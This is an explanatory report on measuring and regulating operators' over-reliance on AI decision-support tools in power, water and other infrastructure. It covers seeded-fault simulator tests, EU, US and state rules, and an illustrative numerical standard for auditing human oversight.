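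An operator who does four drills a year, with three errors in each, would need almost five years to complete 59 trials. Twelve operators would face 144 errors in a single year, enough to support a claim about the group, but a good average can hide one operator who follows most of the errors. The group's trials are also not fully independent, because some operators are consistently better than others. If each operator does five trials and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, 60 trials give about as much information as 33 independent ones (60 ÷ 1.8). Operators who have finished may also tell colleagues what to look for, so different operators need different errors.

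### Artificial error rates

To collect enough wrong outputs in a reasonable time, testers make the tool fail far more often than it does in service. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI gave the best suggestion in five of eight trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one.

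People search differently when errors are common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. Later experiments suggested that the improvement came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback, and that it applied mainly to targets similar to those in the extra trials.

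Seeded faults may make operators more alert while the test lasts, so the measured over-reliance rate is probably lower than the real one. They may also make operators better at finding stuck meters but not other faults. Lowering the tool's error rate reduces the distortion but makes the test much longer. At two minutes a decision, a test with 59 errors takes about 20 hours of simulator time if the tool is wrong one time in ten, and almost 200 hours if it is wrong one time in 100.

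The artificial rate also affects what the results imply for the control room. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate. If rejections lead to the actions assumed in the 400-decision example, the share of decisions that end up wrong is

*e* × *O* + (1 − *e*) × *U*

With *O* = 55% and *U* = 5%, operators make as many mistakes as the tool alone when *e* is 10%, as in the example. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time in service, then out of 10,000 decisions the operators follow 55 wrong outputs and reject 495 right ones. They make 550 mistakes, while the tool alone would make 100. A crew that matches the tool in the simulator could make many more mistakes than the tool in real use. At the costs assumed earlier, $500,000 for a missed error and $10,000 for a wrongful rejection, the crew's mistakes would still cost less than the tool's.

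This calculation assumes that *O* and *U* stay the same when errors become rare, but the experiment with the letter T gives reason to doubt that. Operators who rarely see an error may reject fewer correct outputs and follow more wrong ones, so the utility should treat the result as a rough estimate.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airport security has used planted errors on real shifts for years. Threat image projection inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. If the screener flags the bag, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how airports use each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats that the screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate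 must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

This shows that an industry can routinely test staff, score them, and attach consequences to the scores. The test measures whether people find threats, not whether they resist wrong advice, so it isn't direct evidence about over-reliance. It most closely resembles the problem of the missing warning.

A weakness of the method is that screeners may recognize the test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% either contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%). The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but if screeners caught every unrealistic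 image because it looked odd, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%.

The hit rate also needs to be reported with the false alarm rate, because a screener who flagged every bag would have a hit rate of 100%, just as an operator who rejects every recommendation has an over-reliance rate of zero. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the four possible outcomes of a screener's decision, including false alarms on harmless bags.

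Collecting the results was difficult in the United States. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, charts the share of airports that did not report their results in fiscal years 2009 to 2014. GAO attributed the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading, and found that the missing data limited the screening agency's ability to use the results for training. According to GAO, the screening agency also concluded that pass rates from one of its covert tests, in which role players went through checkpoints, were unreliable. A utility can avoid some of these problems by having the simulator automatically store each result with the planted error, the tool's version and the operator's action.

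### Why not to seed live systems

Planting a fictional gun does little harm, because the worst result is usually a short delay to one bag. But a false overload reading planted on a live grid could lead an operator to open a real switch. It might also spread to the state estimator, other tools and a neighbouring company's screens before anyone removes it. And if operators know that some warnings are tests, they may dismiss a real one as a drill.

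A simulator avoids these dangers, as does a copy of the control-room software that receives live data but cannot send commands. Neither is as convincing as a real shift. Operators usually know when they are in a simulator and may check more carefully. The utility can reduce this effect by running long sessions in which most hours contain no planted error, and by asking operators afterwards which outputs they suspected were tests. If they catch 80% of the faults they took for tests and 40% of the others, 40% is the better guide to a normal shift. The utility should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when or with which faults.

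Maintenance planning allows a test closer to live operation. The utility can take the old readings from a transformer that crews have already replaced, put them into the planning queue under another number, and assign a falsely healthy score. If the planner postpones the inspection, no equipment is at risk. The utility must remove the false record before it reaches a work order or the model's retraining data.

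### The Pacific Northwest method

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have developed a method for testing how grid operators use a tool (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*). They applied it to ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend what to do when the loss of one more piece of equipment would overload others or upset the voltage.

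The test took place in a replica of a utility's control room, with a standard model grid of 118 connection points. The operator faced seven scenarios of varying difficulty, each with and without ACAT. One console stood in for the real grid, and the other let the operator try out a solution first. The researchers recorded:

- the time from the start of the problem to the solution;
- an action penalty, which grows with the number and size of the changes made to the grid;
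- a system penalty, which adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits afterwards;
- variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises;
- answers to questionnaires about trust and workload, and comments in interviews.

Only one person tested ACAT, over three partial days. He found that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and he avoided using it in many scenarios. ACAT identified places by number, but operators know substations by name. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often, and he solved every scenario without disconnecting any.

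The results support combining several measures. In one scenario, the operator took about twice as long with ACAT as without it and trusted it less than his written procedures, yet his action penalty was roughly half as large. In another, he was faster with ACAT but left the grid with a larger system penalty. He had found a complete solution on the trial console but skipped one of its steps on the main console because he was confident he didn't need it. He still gave his own performance the highest possible score in every scenario. His questionnaires showed little difference in workload, but his heartbeat suggested more effort with ACAT in at least three scenarios.

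One person's results cannot establish whether ACAT helps operators in general. The operator also became faster over the sessions, so some differences may come from practice and trial order. Wenskovitch and colleagues treat the work as a way to give developers quick feedback, and even one operator's complaint about substation names was useful for that purpose.

The test also did not measure over-reliance, because the researchers planted no wrong recommendations. They describe the operator's avoidance of ACAT as disuse, but it counts as under-reliance only where the advice was right, and some of the advice was probably wrong. A utility could adapt the method by having an engineer label each recommendation as right or wrong and by adding seeded faults. Twelve operators with five faults each would provide 60 trials, though fewer than 60 would be independent.

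Simulator results also need to be compared with normal work. In *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, slides from the same laboratory, Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) recommend first studying the existing work through interviews and observation, then checking whether a tool reduces the risks of that work without adding new ones. An observer on a night shift might notice that operators silence ACAT's successor whenever the telephone rings, which a simulator session with a single operator would not reveal.

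### The operation without the tool

How long operators take to detect a tool failure depends heavily on how the tool fails. They notice a blank screen at once. They may take much longer to notice a screen that has frozen on its last output, and longer still if the tool keeps producing plausible but wrong figures. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators took about 88 minutes to recognise that they had a computer problem. A drill that only switches the tool off would not have tested for such a delay, so utilities should measure detection time separately for each type of failure.

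Suppose eight crews face a frozen screen in an hour-long drill. Seven notice after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 minutes, and one never does. If the utility leaves out that last crew because it has no time to record, the average is under five minutes and looks reassuring. The utility should record that crew as "over 60 minutes" and report both the median (4.5 minutes) and the share of crews that missed the failure (one in eight).

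The fallback drill described earlier can also measure the time to recover, provided that the utility does not count any decision that an engineer later finds unsafe. The sum of the time to notice and the time to recover determines whether a crew acts soon enough. If an overload leaves 30 minutes to act, a crew that takes nine minutes to notice and 25 to recover is four minutes too late, even if each time is acceptable on its own.

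The organization also has to know whether its operators are getting worse at working without the tool. It can test them each year on past situations with the tool switched off, changing the situations but keeping the difficulty similar so that they can't rely on remembered answers. Testing them before the tool goes into service provides a baseline. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes tracking changes in unaided ability alongside the gain from working with AI, but has tested its measures only on simulated people, whose skills rise and fall by rules the researchers chose.

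Small declines in accuracy are hard to detect. If operators were right in 82.5% of unaided decisions one year and 75% the next, chance could plausibly explain the drop if there were 100 decisions in each year, but not if there were 400. A utility with few operators may have to combine several years of results or use a finer score than right or wrong, such as the size of each forecaster's error in megawatts.

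## What current rules require and what they leave unmeasured

Rules in Europe and North America require infrastructure companies to keep records, train staff and report incidents, and a few official documents identify over-reliance as a danger. None of the main rules limits the share of a tool's wrong outputs that operators may follow, or requires anyone to measure it. Some set numerical requirements for closely related matters, such as how quickly a control room must get its backup running.

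### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The main requirements of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. An infrastructure tool is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in operating critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and oil pipelines are not on this list. Much railway equipment comes under separate EU product law, and the Act's requirements will apply to it only when the EU adds them to that law.

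Whether a forecasting or maintenance tool is high-risk therefore depends on what "safety component" means. In the text adopted in 2024, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. That could cover a great deal, since a bad demand forecast can contribute to a blackout. But the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation without being binding, describes something narrower. It refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people and that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that narrower reading, common tools might fall as follows:

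| Tool | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Probably not | The grid needs a forecast to function, and the forecast protects nothing directly |
| Warning of an overloaded line | Probably | It exists to prevent damage, like a water-pressure monitor |
| Load-shedding recommendations | Probably | A wrong list can bring down the grid or cut off a hospital |
| Model that ranks small transformers for inspection | Doubtful | A missed fault can damage property, but only after a planner postpones the visit |
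| Assistant that summarises outage requests | Probably not | It helps with paperwork, although it could overlook a dangerous conflict |

All of these are arguable. The Act gave the European Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but it missed the deadline. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) advises power companies with European operations to assess for themselves whether their systems qualify.

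A tool on the list can still be exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person. The supplier makes this judgement before selling the tool, but the tool's influence depends on how people use it. A switching assistant classed as preparatory would keep that label in the supplier's paperwork even if operators later approved all its plans without reading them.

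### What the Act demands of suppliers and utilities

Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations.

Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias is weak because it sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch. A supplier could point to a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course to show compliance. In the earlier example with 400 decisions, operators followed 55% of the tool's wrong outputs, and they could have done so while fully understanding automation bias.

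For the tool itself, the Act requires suppliers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that they choose beforehand, and to state its accuracy in the instructions. A supplier could decide that an overload warning should catch 90% of overloads across the year, and pass with 92% even if most of the misses came in heatwaves. An authority could object that this threshold doesn't suit the tool's purpose, but it would have no official figure to use instead. For infrastructure tools, the supplier also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

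A utility that uses a high-risk tool must follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. A utility that builds a tool for its own use also takes on the supplier's duties. For a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

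An inspector could check most of the current oversight requirements using job descriptions, training certificates and logs. These records would show that somebody was responsible for oversight, but not whether that person caught any errors.

Utilities must keep a tool's automatic logs for at least six months, which is long enough to review a day-ahead forecast but too short for maintenance decisions. Suppose a model rates a transformer as healthy in January, a planner postpones the inspection, and the transformer fails in October. If the utility keeps logs for only the minimum period, it will have deleted the January record in July, and nobody can establish what the planner saw. The Act also does not expressly require the logs to show whether the operator accepted or rejected an output, and without that record nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate.

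The Act's shortest reporting deadline applies only after serious harm. If a high-risk tool leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days of learning of it. The Act requires no report when an operator follows a wrong recommendation but the line happens to have spare capacity, although such near misses would reveal over-reliance before it caused a blackout.

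### A later start and unfinished standards

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. A tool already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties. The utility might retrain the model every spring to keep it accurate as conditions depart from the training data. It is debatable whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change.

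Late technical standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October. Another draft covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The drafters could include a test of over-reliance in it, but the Act does not require one.

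Existing standards offer little guidance. CISA and its partner agencies say that international AI standards mostly suit office and data-centre computing rather than industrial equipment. The alternatives they list, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), are about cybersecurity.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance that addresses dependence more directly than the EU Act does. They list "AI Dependency" as a risk in its own right and warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when an AI system fails.

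CISA's guidance has less on how to remedy dependence on AI than on the problem itself. For drift and false alarms, CISA refers readers to its advice on monitoring, but for AI dependency it refers them only to its advice on educating staff. That advice recommends that operators check against other sensors and ask for a clear account of how the AI system reached its outputs. The experiments on explanations gave mixed results, however, and CISA later concedes that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial systems.

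CISA also recommends that companies know when a tool is likely to fail, compare its false alarms with the number of real faults, and return to non-AI systems if its performance drops below a threshold. It does not suggest what the threshold should be or how to choose it. In the fictional generator example, the tool has to predict failures 30 days ahead and its data may use no more than 80% of the network's capacity, but erroneous alarms need only be "rare". A manager could call a 5% false-alarm rate rare, and with 10,000 transformers that rate produced about 498 false alarms. The example also sets no limit on how many failures the tool may miss.

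In another example, CISA describes the records a company should keep for a maintenance tool, which include timestamps, inputs and outputs, but doesn't mention the planner's response. A utility that followed the example exactly could reconstruct what the tool did but wouldn't know whether anyone had questioned its output.

The guidance is firmer about language models, which CISA says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. Like the equipment suppliers' clear rule, this is easier to audit than operators' dependence on AI, but it doesn't settle whether an operator may make a safety decision after reading a language model's summary.

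Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. CISA advises companies to have suppliers disclose any sign that a product's AI can give improper advice, and to keep control themselves over when its AI features are switched on. A utility can write both conditions into a purchase agreement. CISA also refers companies to another voluntary document, the *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards agency.

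### North American reliability standards

Companies that run the high-voltage grid in North America already work under binding standards from NERC, and in the United States a violation can cost more than $1 million a day. NERC wrote these standards for grid operation in general, but several set numbers or tests for problems close to over-reliance:

- Transmission operators must make sure that somebody assesses the state of their system at least once every 30 minutes.
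- A control room must have a monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor has failed.
- After losing its main control centre, a company must have the backup fully working within two hours. It must prove this in a yearly test that runs the backup for at least two continuous hours.
- A company may maintain its protective relays at intervals based on their past performance instead of fixed ones, provided that problems turn up in no more than 4% of a group. It must still maintain at least 5% of each group every year.

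The alarm monitor addresses the silent failure that misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, but it would not help with a forecasting tool that keeps running and produces plausible but wrong figures. The two-hour limit does not apply when a single tool fails, because the control centre is still working. A utility could therefore lose its load forecast and take five hours to produce one by hand without breaking either rule.

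The relay standard is the closest existing precedent for rules on predictive maintenance. A company with 1,000 relays in a group must maintain at least 50 a year, however good their record. If three of the 50 have problems, the rate is 6%, and the company needs a plan to bring it back under 4% within three years. The 5% minimum also preserves the evidence that a utility loses when it stops inspecting equipment that a model rates as healthy. The standard covers protection equipment rather than the transformers in the earlier examples, but it specifies a quantity, a test method, a threshold and a consequence, so a measurable standard for maintenance is possible.

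The standards leave some legal uncertainty about AI. Mondaq raises the question of whether a company faces the same enforcement when an AI-driven decision breaks a standard as when a human decision does. The case for equal treatment looks strong for decision-support tools, since an operator chose to act. According to Mondaq, NERC sets penalties by considering factors such as the company's compliance history, whether it reported the violation itself, and whether it had a compliance programme. Mondaq does not list how carefully operators checked their tools, although a utility might offer good test results as evidence of its programme.

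NERC's cybersecurity standards affect AI tools more directly. Companies must control access to critical systems, manage changes to them and assess their vulnerabilities. Mondaq notes that this may be difficult if a supplier often updates a model or the model runs with little human oversight. These rules can make it possible to tell which version of a model was running on the day of an accident, but they don't require anyone to check whether operators catch fewer errors after an update.

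NERC also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in 2024, but it is not binding. According to Mondaq, the reliability standards that apply to AI in 2026 are still the general ones. An executive order in June 2026 directed US agencies to strengthen federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and give infrastructure companies AI tools for cyber defence. These measures mainly address attacks rather than operators' over-reliance on their own tools.

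### Inquiries in New York, Arizona and Connecticut

NERC's standards generally do not cover water systems, gas systems, or the local networks that deliver power to homes and businesses. In the United States, state commissions regulate most of the private companies that run these systems. According to Mondaq, no state commission had specifically addressed utilities' operational use of AI by August 2026, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination.

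A few weeks later, on 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to require gas, water and electric utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the review will look at how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. An official of the state's Department of Public Service called possible failures or misconfigurations of AI in critical infrastructure "a new risk category" for the commission. National Grid, one of the companies affected, said it would provide the requested inventory.

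The New York order that *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes as an audit requires utilities to report on their own AI use, and they show compliance by filing on time. Its only numerical requirements are the 60-day deadline and two reports a year. The commission plans to use the answers to decide what regulations it needs, so the order is better understood as preparation for a standard than as a standard itself. Public accounts of the first filings are hard to find.

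The reports' usefulness will depend on how much detail the commission asks for. Suppose two utilities use the same demand forecast, but one still employs a forecaster who prepares a separate estimate and the other has abolished that post. If the report covers only the tool, its type and its purpose, the two entries will be identical. If the commission also asked who could do the work without the tool, the entries would differ, and because the reports come every six months, the commission could see the answer change.

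Arizona is asking electric, gas and water utilities about their use of AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, under docket AU-00000A-26-0060. Mondaq expected a workshop for interested parties in October 2026. Forecasting is one of the most established uses of these tools, but the inquiry only requests information and sets no performance requirement.

In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for an "extensive" review of AI in electric, gas and water systems. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that they cited statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, the officials requested details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols for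 using it, as well as information about outside suppliers and maintenance technology in power plants.

The question about human oversight comes closer to addressing over-reliance than anything reported from New York or Arizona. But a utility could answer it by stating that a person approves every recommendation, which wouldn't show how many errors that person catches. The petition places no duty on the utilities, because the regulator must first decide whether to open the review.

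### How nuclear regulation differs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the performance of operators as well as their equipment. Licensed reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. If they fail, the NRC can require more training before they return to licensed duties. The simulator scenarios routinely include failed instruments, so operators must notice the wrong reading and respond correctly. The test is close to a seeded-fault test with consequences for failing, although the NRC did not design it to measure reliance on AI advice.

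In its guidance for reviewing control-room designs, the NRC also expects designers to test how people and equipment work together before a control room goes into service. Designers run crews through realistic scenarios in a simulator and compare the results with criteria fixed in advance. The NERC standards described above require no equivalent test when a grid company installs a tool that recommends actions.

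Nuclear plants can support this system because they have full simulators and few licensed operators. A water company with four people on shift could not copy all of it, but it could still have its operators tested on a fixed schedule and use the results to decide who needs further training to keep working.

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) points out that human-factors guidance from the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency covers the companies they oversee but not the regulator's own use of AI to review safety documents. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, argues that if AI summaries are usually right, reviewers may gradually stop reading the underlying evidence. Reviewers have months to decide, which removes some of the pressure to accept a summary but also gives this habit time to form. AI is not yet widely used in nuclear reviews,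 so the warning is based mainly on medicine, aviation and defence.

The warning matters for any regime that relies on paperwork. If New York's staff used a language model to summarise hundreds of pages of utility reports, they could miss a system that the summary left out, which would be an omission error by the regulator. A utility could also use AI to write its oversight records, and the file would then look complete even though no one had thought about the tool. Stein's question for a safety review is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

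Stein also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while having to comply with procedures did not have the same protective effect. This partly supports the EU's requirement that utilities assign oversight to particular people. But recording a person's name doesn't show that they feel responsible or have enough time on shift to act on that responsibility.

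### Duty, evidence and threshold

The table sets out the duty in each regime that comes closest to over-reliance, with the position in late 2026.

| Regime and status | Whom it binds | Nearest duty | Evidence of compliance | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, suppliers (from December 2027) | Suppliers of high-risk tools | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Design documents, instructions and the supplier's own assessment | None for reliance; suppliers choose the thresholds for the tool |
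| EU AI Act, users (from December 2027) | Utilities that use high-risk tools | Assign competent people to oversight and monitor the tool | Training records and logs | Logs kept for at least six months |
| CISA and partners (December 2025) | Nobody | Train staff, keep manual skills and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | None required | None outside fictional examples |
| NERC standards (in force) | High-voltage grid companies | Detect alarm failures and keep a working backup | Equipment records and yearly backup tests | Backup working within two hours; none for reliance on AI |
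| New York order (September 2026) | Gas, water and electric utilities | Report on AI use | Reports filed on time | 60 days, then twice a year |
| Arizona docket (open in 2026) | No performance duty yet | Answer questions about AI in forecasting, procurement and planning | Written answers | None |
| Connecticut petition (October 2026) | Nobody unless the regulator acts | Would require details of human oversight | Would be a report on each system | None |
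| US nuclear operator licensing (in force) | Licensed reactor operators and their employers | Show that operators can run the plant, including with failed instruments | Simulator and written test results | Operating test every year, written examination at least every two; none for reliance on AI |

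## Writing and auditing a measurable standard

The EU's duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias addresses over-reliance more directly than any other binding rule on AI, but it includes no numerical requirement. The argument for adding numbers to some duties is that operators and their companies have good reasons to check a reliable tool less and less, while the public bears much of the loss from errors that nobody catches. An inspector cannot test whether somebody is "aware", but a utility can measure how often its operators follow a tool when it is wrong, so a regulator can limit that rate. Each of these claims has exceptions, and the exceptions affect which duties should carry numbers.

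### Testing the argument

The company would have a financial reason to cut checks on a very reliable tool even if every operator were diligent. The claim about checking therefore does not depend on the size of the psychological effects in control rooms, which is uncertain. If the company also bore the whole loss from a missed error, cutting the checks would be the right decision and a regulator would have no reason to object.

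Companies often do not bear the whole loss. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court ruled that the utility, Con Edison, owed him nothing because his landlord bought the power for the stairs, even though another court had already found the company grossly negligent. This argument is much weaker for a small transformer, whose failure affects one street. A regulator that sets a utility's prices could also let it charge customers for the checks. But a utility usually keeps any savings until the regulator next resets prices, so unless somebody verified that the checks took place, it could collect the money and still abolish the forecaster's post.

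The EU's oversight duty can be tested, at least partly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches it to specific checks, such as confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time, which an inspector can do by pressing the override button. This covers much of the duty if *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is right that the law requires a person who is able to override the tool, not merely one who is present. However, a working button does not show that anyone would press it when they should, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who approves every decision without judgement is not really an overseer. A written exam could test what operators know about automation bias, but to find out whether that knowledge helps, an examiner has to watch what they do when the tool is wrong. The natural way to report the result is as a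 number.

The weakest claim is that a utility can measure reliance well enough to regulate it. Seeded-fault tests use simulators and include far more errors than staff meet in normal service, and nobody appears to have shown that utilities with low over-reliance rates have fewer accidents. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, an over-reliance rate is only an indirect measure of how well oversight works. Airports and nuclear plants show that regulators can test staff routinely and act on the results, but not that such tests would prevent blackouts.

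A regulator can already set numerical standards for things that an auditor can count or time directly, such as complete records and the delay before staff can work without the tool. For over-reliance, the regulator would do better to have utilities measure and report their rates for two years, then set a threshold based on the results. Both kinds of rule should apply only to decisions that could seriously harm people outside the company.

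### An illustrative standard

The table outlines such a standard for a high-voltage grid company with 12 operators. The standard covers only tools that influence severe decisions, such as load shedding. All the thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Test | Threshold | Frequency | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | An auditor draws 100 decisions at random and tries to reconstruct each one | At least 95 reconstructed | Yearly | The company has 90 days to repair its records, and the tool may inform but not recommend until then |
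| Forecast range in extreme conditions | Engineers replay 40 past extreme days with the current version of the tool | The true figure falls inside the tool's 90% range on at least 32 days | Before use and after each major update | Staff use the fallback in those conditions |
| Over-reliance rate | Operators face 60 seeded faults in a simulator, half of them wrong recommendations and half missing warnings | At most two errors get past operators in each half | Yearly | Operators retrain and retake the failed half within 60 days, and a second person approves severe actions until they pass |
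| Under-reliance rate | The same sessions contain 540 right outputs | Operators reject at most 27 | Yearly | The company reviews the display and the training |
| Time to notice and recover | An unannounced drill freezes the display or feeds it wrong figures | The crew makes a safe decision without the tool within 30 minutes of the failure | Twice a year for each crew | The company adds staff or gives the tool a smaller role |
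| Skill without the tool | Forecasters predict demand for 30 past days with the tool off | Average error is at most one-fifth above the level before the tool arrived | Yearly | Forecasters practise more often |

Only the 30-minute limit is based on an existing rule, NERC's requirement that somebody assess the state of the grid at least that often. The tests cover three tasks that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. The drills test handover, in which people take over when the tool fails, and the seeded faults test error detection. The over-reliance and under-reliance limits together address what they call synergy, in which people correct the tool's errors and otherwise trust it, to the point where person and tool do better together than either does alone. The table does not require person and tool to do better together, since a control room may reasonably accept lower overall accuracy to avoid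 a few very serious errors.

A good control room can fail the over-reliance threshold by chance. If its operators truly follow 5% of wrong recommendations and miss 5% of problems the tool doesn't flag, it has only about a 66% chance of passing both halves of the test, so about one such control room in three would fail at the first attempt. The table therefore prescribes retraining and a retest instead of a fine. Operators who truly miss 20% of unflagged problems have about a 4% chance of passing that half the first time and a 9% chance with the retest included. These figures assume independent trials, so the real test would be somewhat less reliable.

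The consequences of failing a test matter as much as the threshold for passing it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* uses a formal model to argue that whether anyone can certify oversight as effective depends partly on how large a penalty courts will enforce. Restricting the tool avoids part of this problem because the company immediately loses some of the tool's savings, without a court having to find harm. But in the 400-decision example, operators were right in 82.5% of cases on their own and the tool in 90%, so switching off the tool after a failed test could cause more errors than it prevented. The table therefore keeps the tool available for information or adds a second person, except where the tool itself has failed its test.

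### Records an auditor needs

An auditor needs five records to judge a single decision. The table shows them for the northern line example, in which a crew had taken the neighbouring line out of service but the tool still counted it as available.

| Record | Northern line example | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Forecast model 4.2 and its settings, in service since 3 June | Whether operators had trained on this version |
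| Output shown | 85% of the line's limit and no warning, at 15:20 | Whether the tool was wrong |
| Evidence available | A shift-log entry from 14:05 about the neighbouring line | Whether the operator could have caught the error |
| Action taken | None, and the operator did not open the shift log | Whether the operator relied on the tool's silence |
| Result | 105% of the limit at 17:00 | How serious the error was |

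Companies are most likely to overlook the evidence that was available to the operator, because it sits in other systems such as the shift log and telephone recordings. Without it, the auditor cannot tell over-reliance from a reasonable decision based on bad data. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which is about AI systems that act on their own, similarly argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the EU AI Act's duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible. A log that records only "15:20, plan accepted" is an example.

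Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a longer chain called decision–action lineage, which runs from the source data through the recommendation, the decision and the action to the effect, with a minimum set of fields at each stage. The term is their own and not an established standard, but the links between stages are useful because, if all records of a decision share a number, an auditor can follow one recommendation from the meter to the switch without matching timestamps by hand.

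Omission errors need a different procedure because the tool produces no recommendation to record. The company can save what each screen shows every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. At 10 megabytes per save, that is roughly one terabyte a year for each screen, which is cheap to store. The auditor should list every overload from the meter readings, then check the saved screens to see whether the tool gave a warning in time.

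In October 2026, an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's work. This is one person's opinion, not a survey finding, but if it is roughly right, most utilities would fail the first row of the illustrative standard, and nobody could calculate an over-reliance rate from their live decisions. WSHU reports that, according to the Connecticut attorney general's office, even the extent of AI use in the state's utility operations is not publicly available.

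Reconstruction is difficult partly because a company may not be able to run the tool again and get the same answer. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes this to models whose output varies and to the data, configurations and policies around them. If the tool is a deterministic forecasting model, the company can save the version and inputs and recalculate the output later, but with a language model it should save the text that the operator saw.

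The sample of 100 decisions is large enough to expose serious gaps. A company missing records for 10% of its decisions has about a 6% chance of passing, while one missing records for 2% has a 98% chance. The company must not choose the sample or learn in advance which decisions are in it.

An auditor should also look at what the utility did after an error. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), Christian Debes of the AI company SPRYFOX says most teams record a confident wrong answer and carry on, because the model is nearly always right and they are under pressure to deliver new features. He recommends treating the error as a serious incident and checking whether similar inputs produce the same failure. A utility can show that it did this by keeping a list of the similar inputs and the results.

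### General principles

One alternative is to state general duties and leave companies to work out the details. The UK government took this approach in its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which gave existing regulators five broad principles and warned that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation. For infrastructure, the argument would be that a threshold written for a forecasting tool in 2026 may make no sense for a language-model assistant in 2029, while a duty to use tools safely would still apply. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that thresholds for effective oversight are hard to set when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Companies can also treat a number as a target and stop thinking about it once they meet it.

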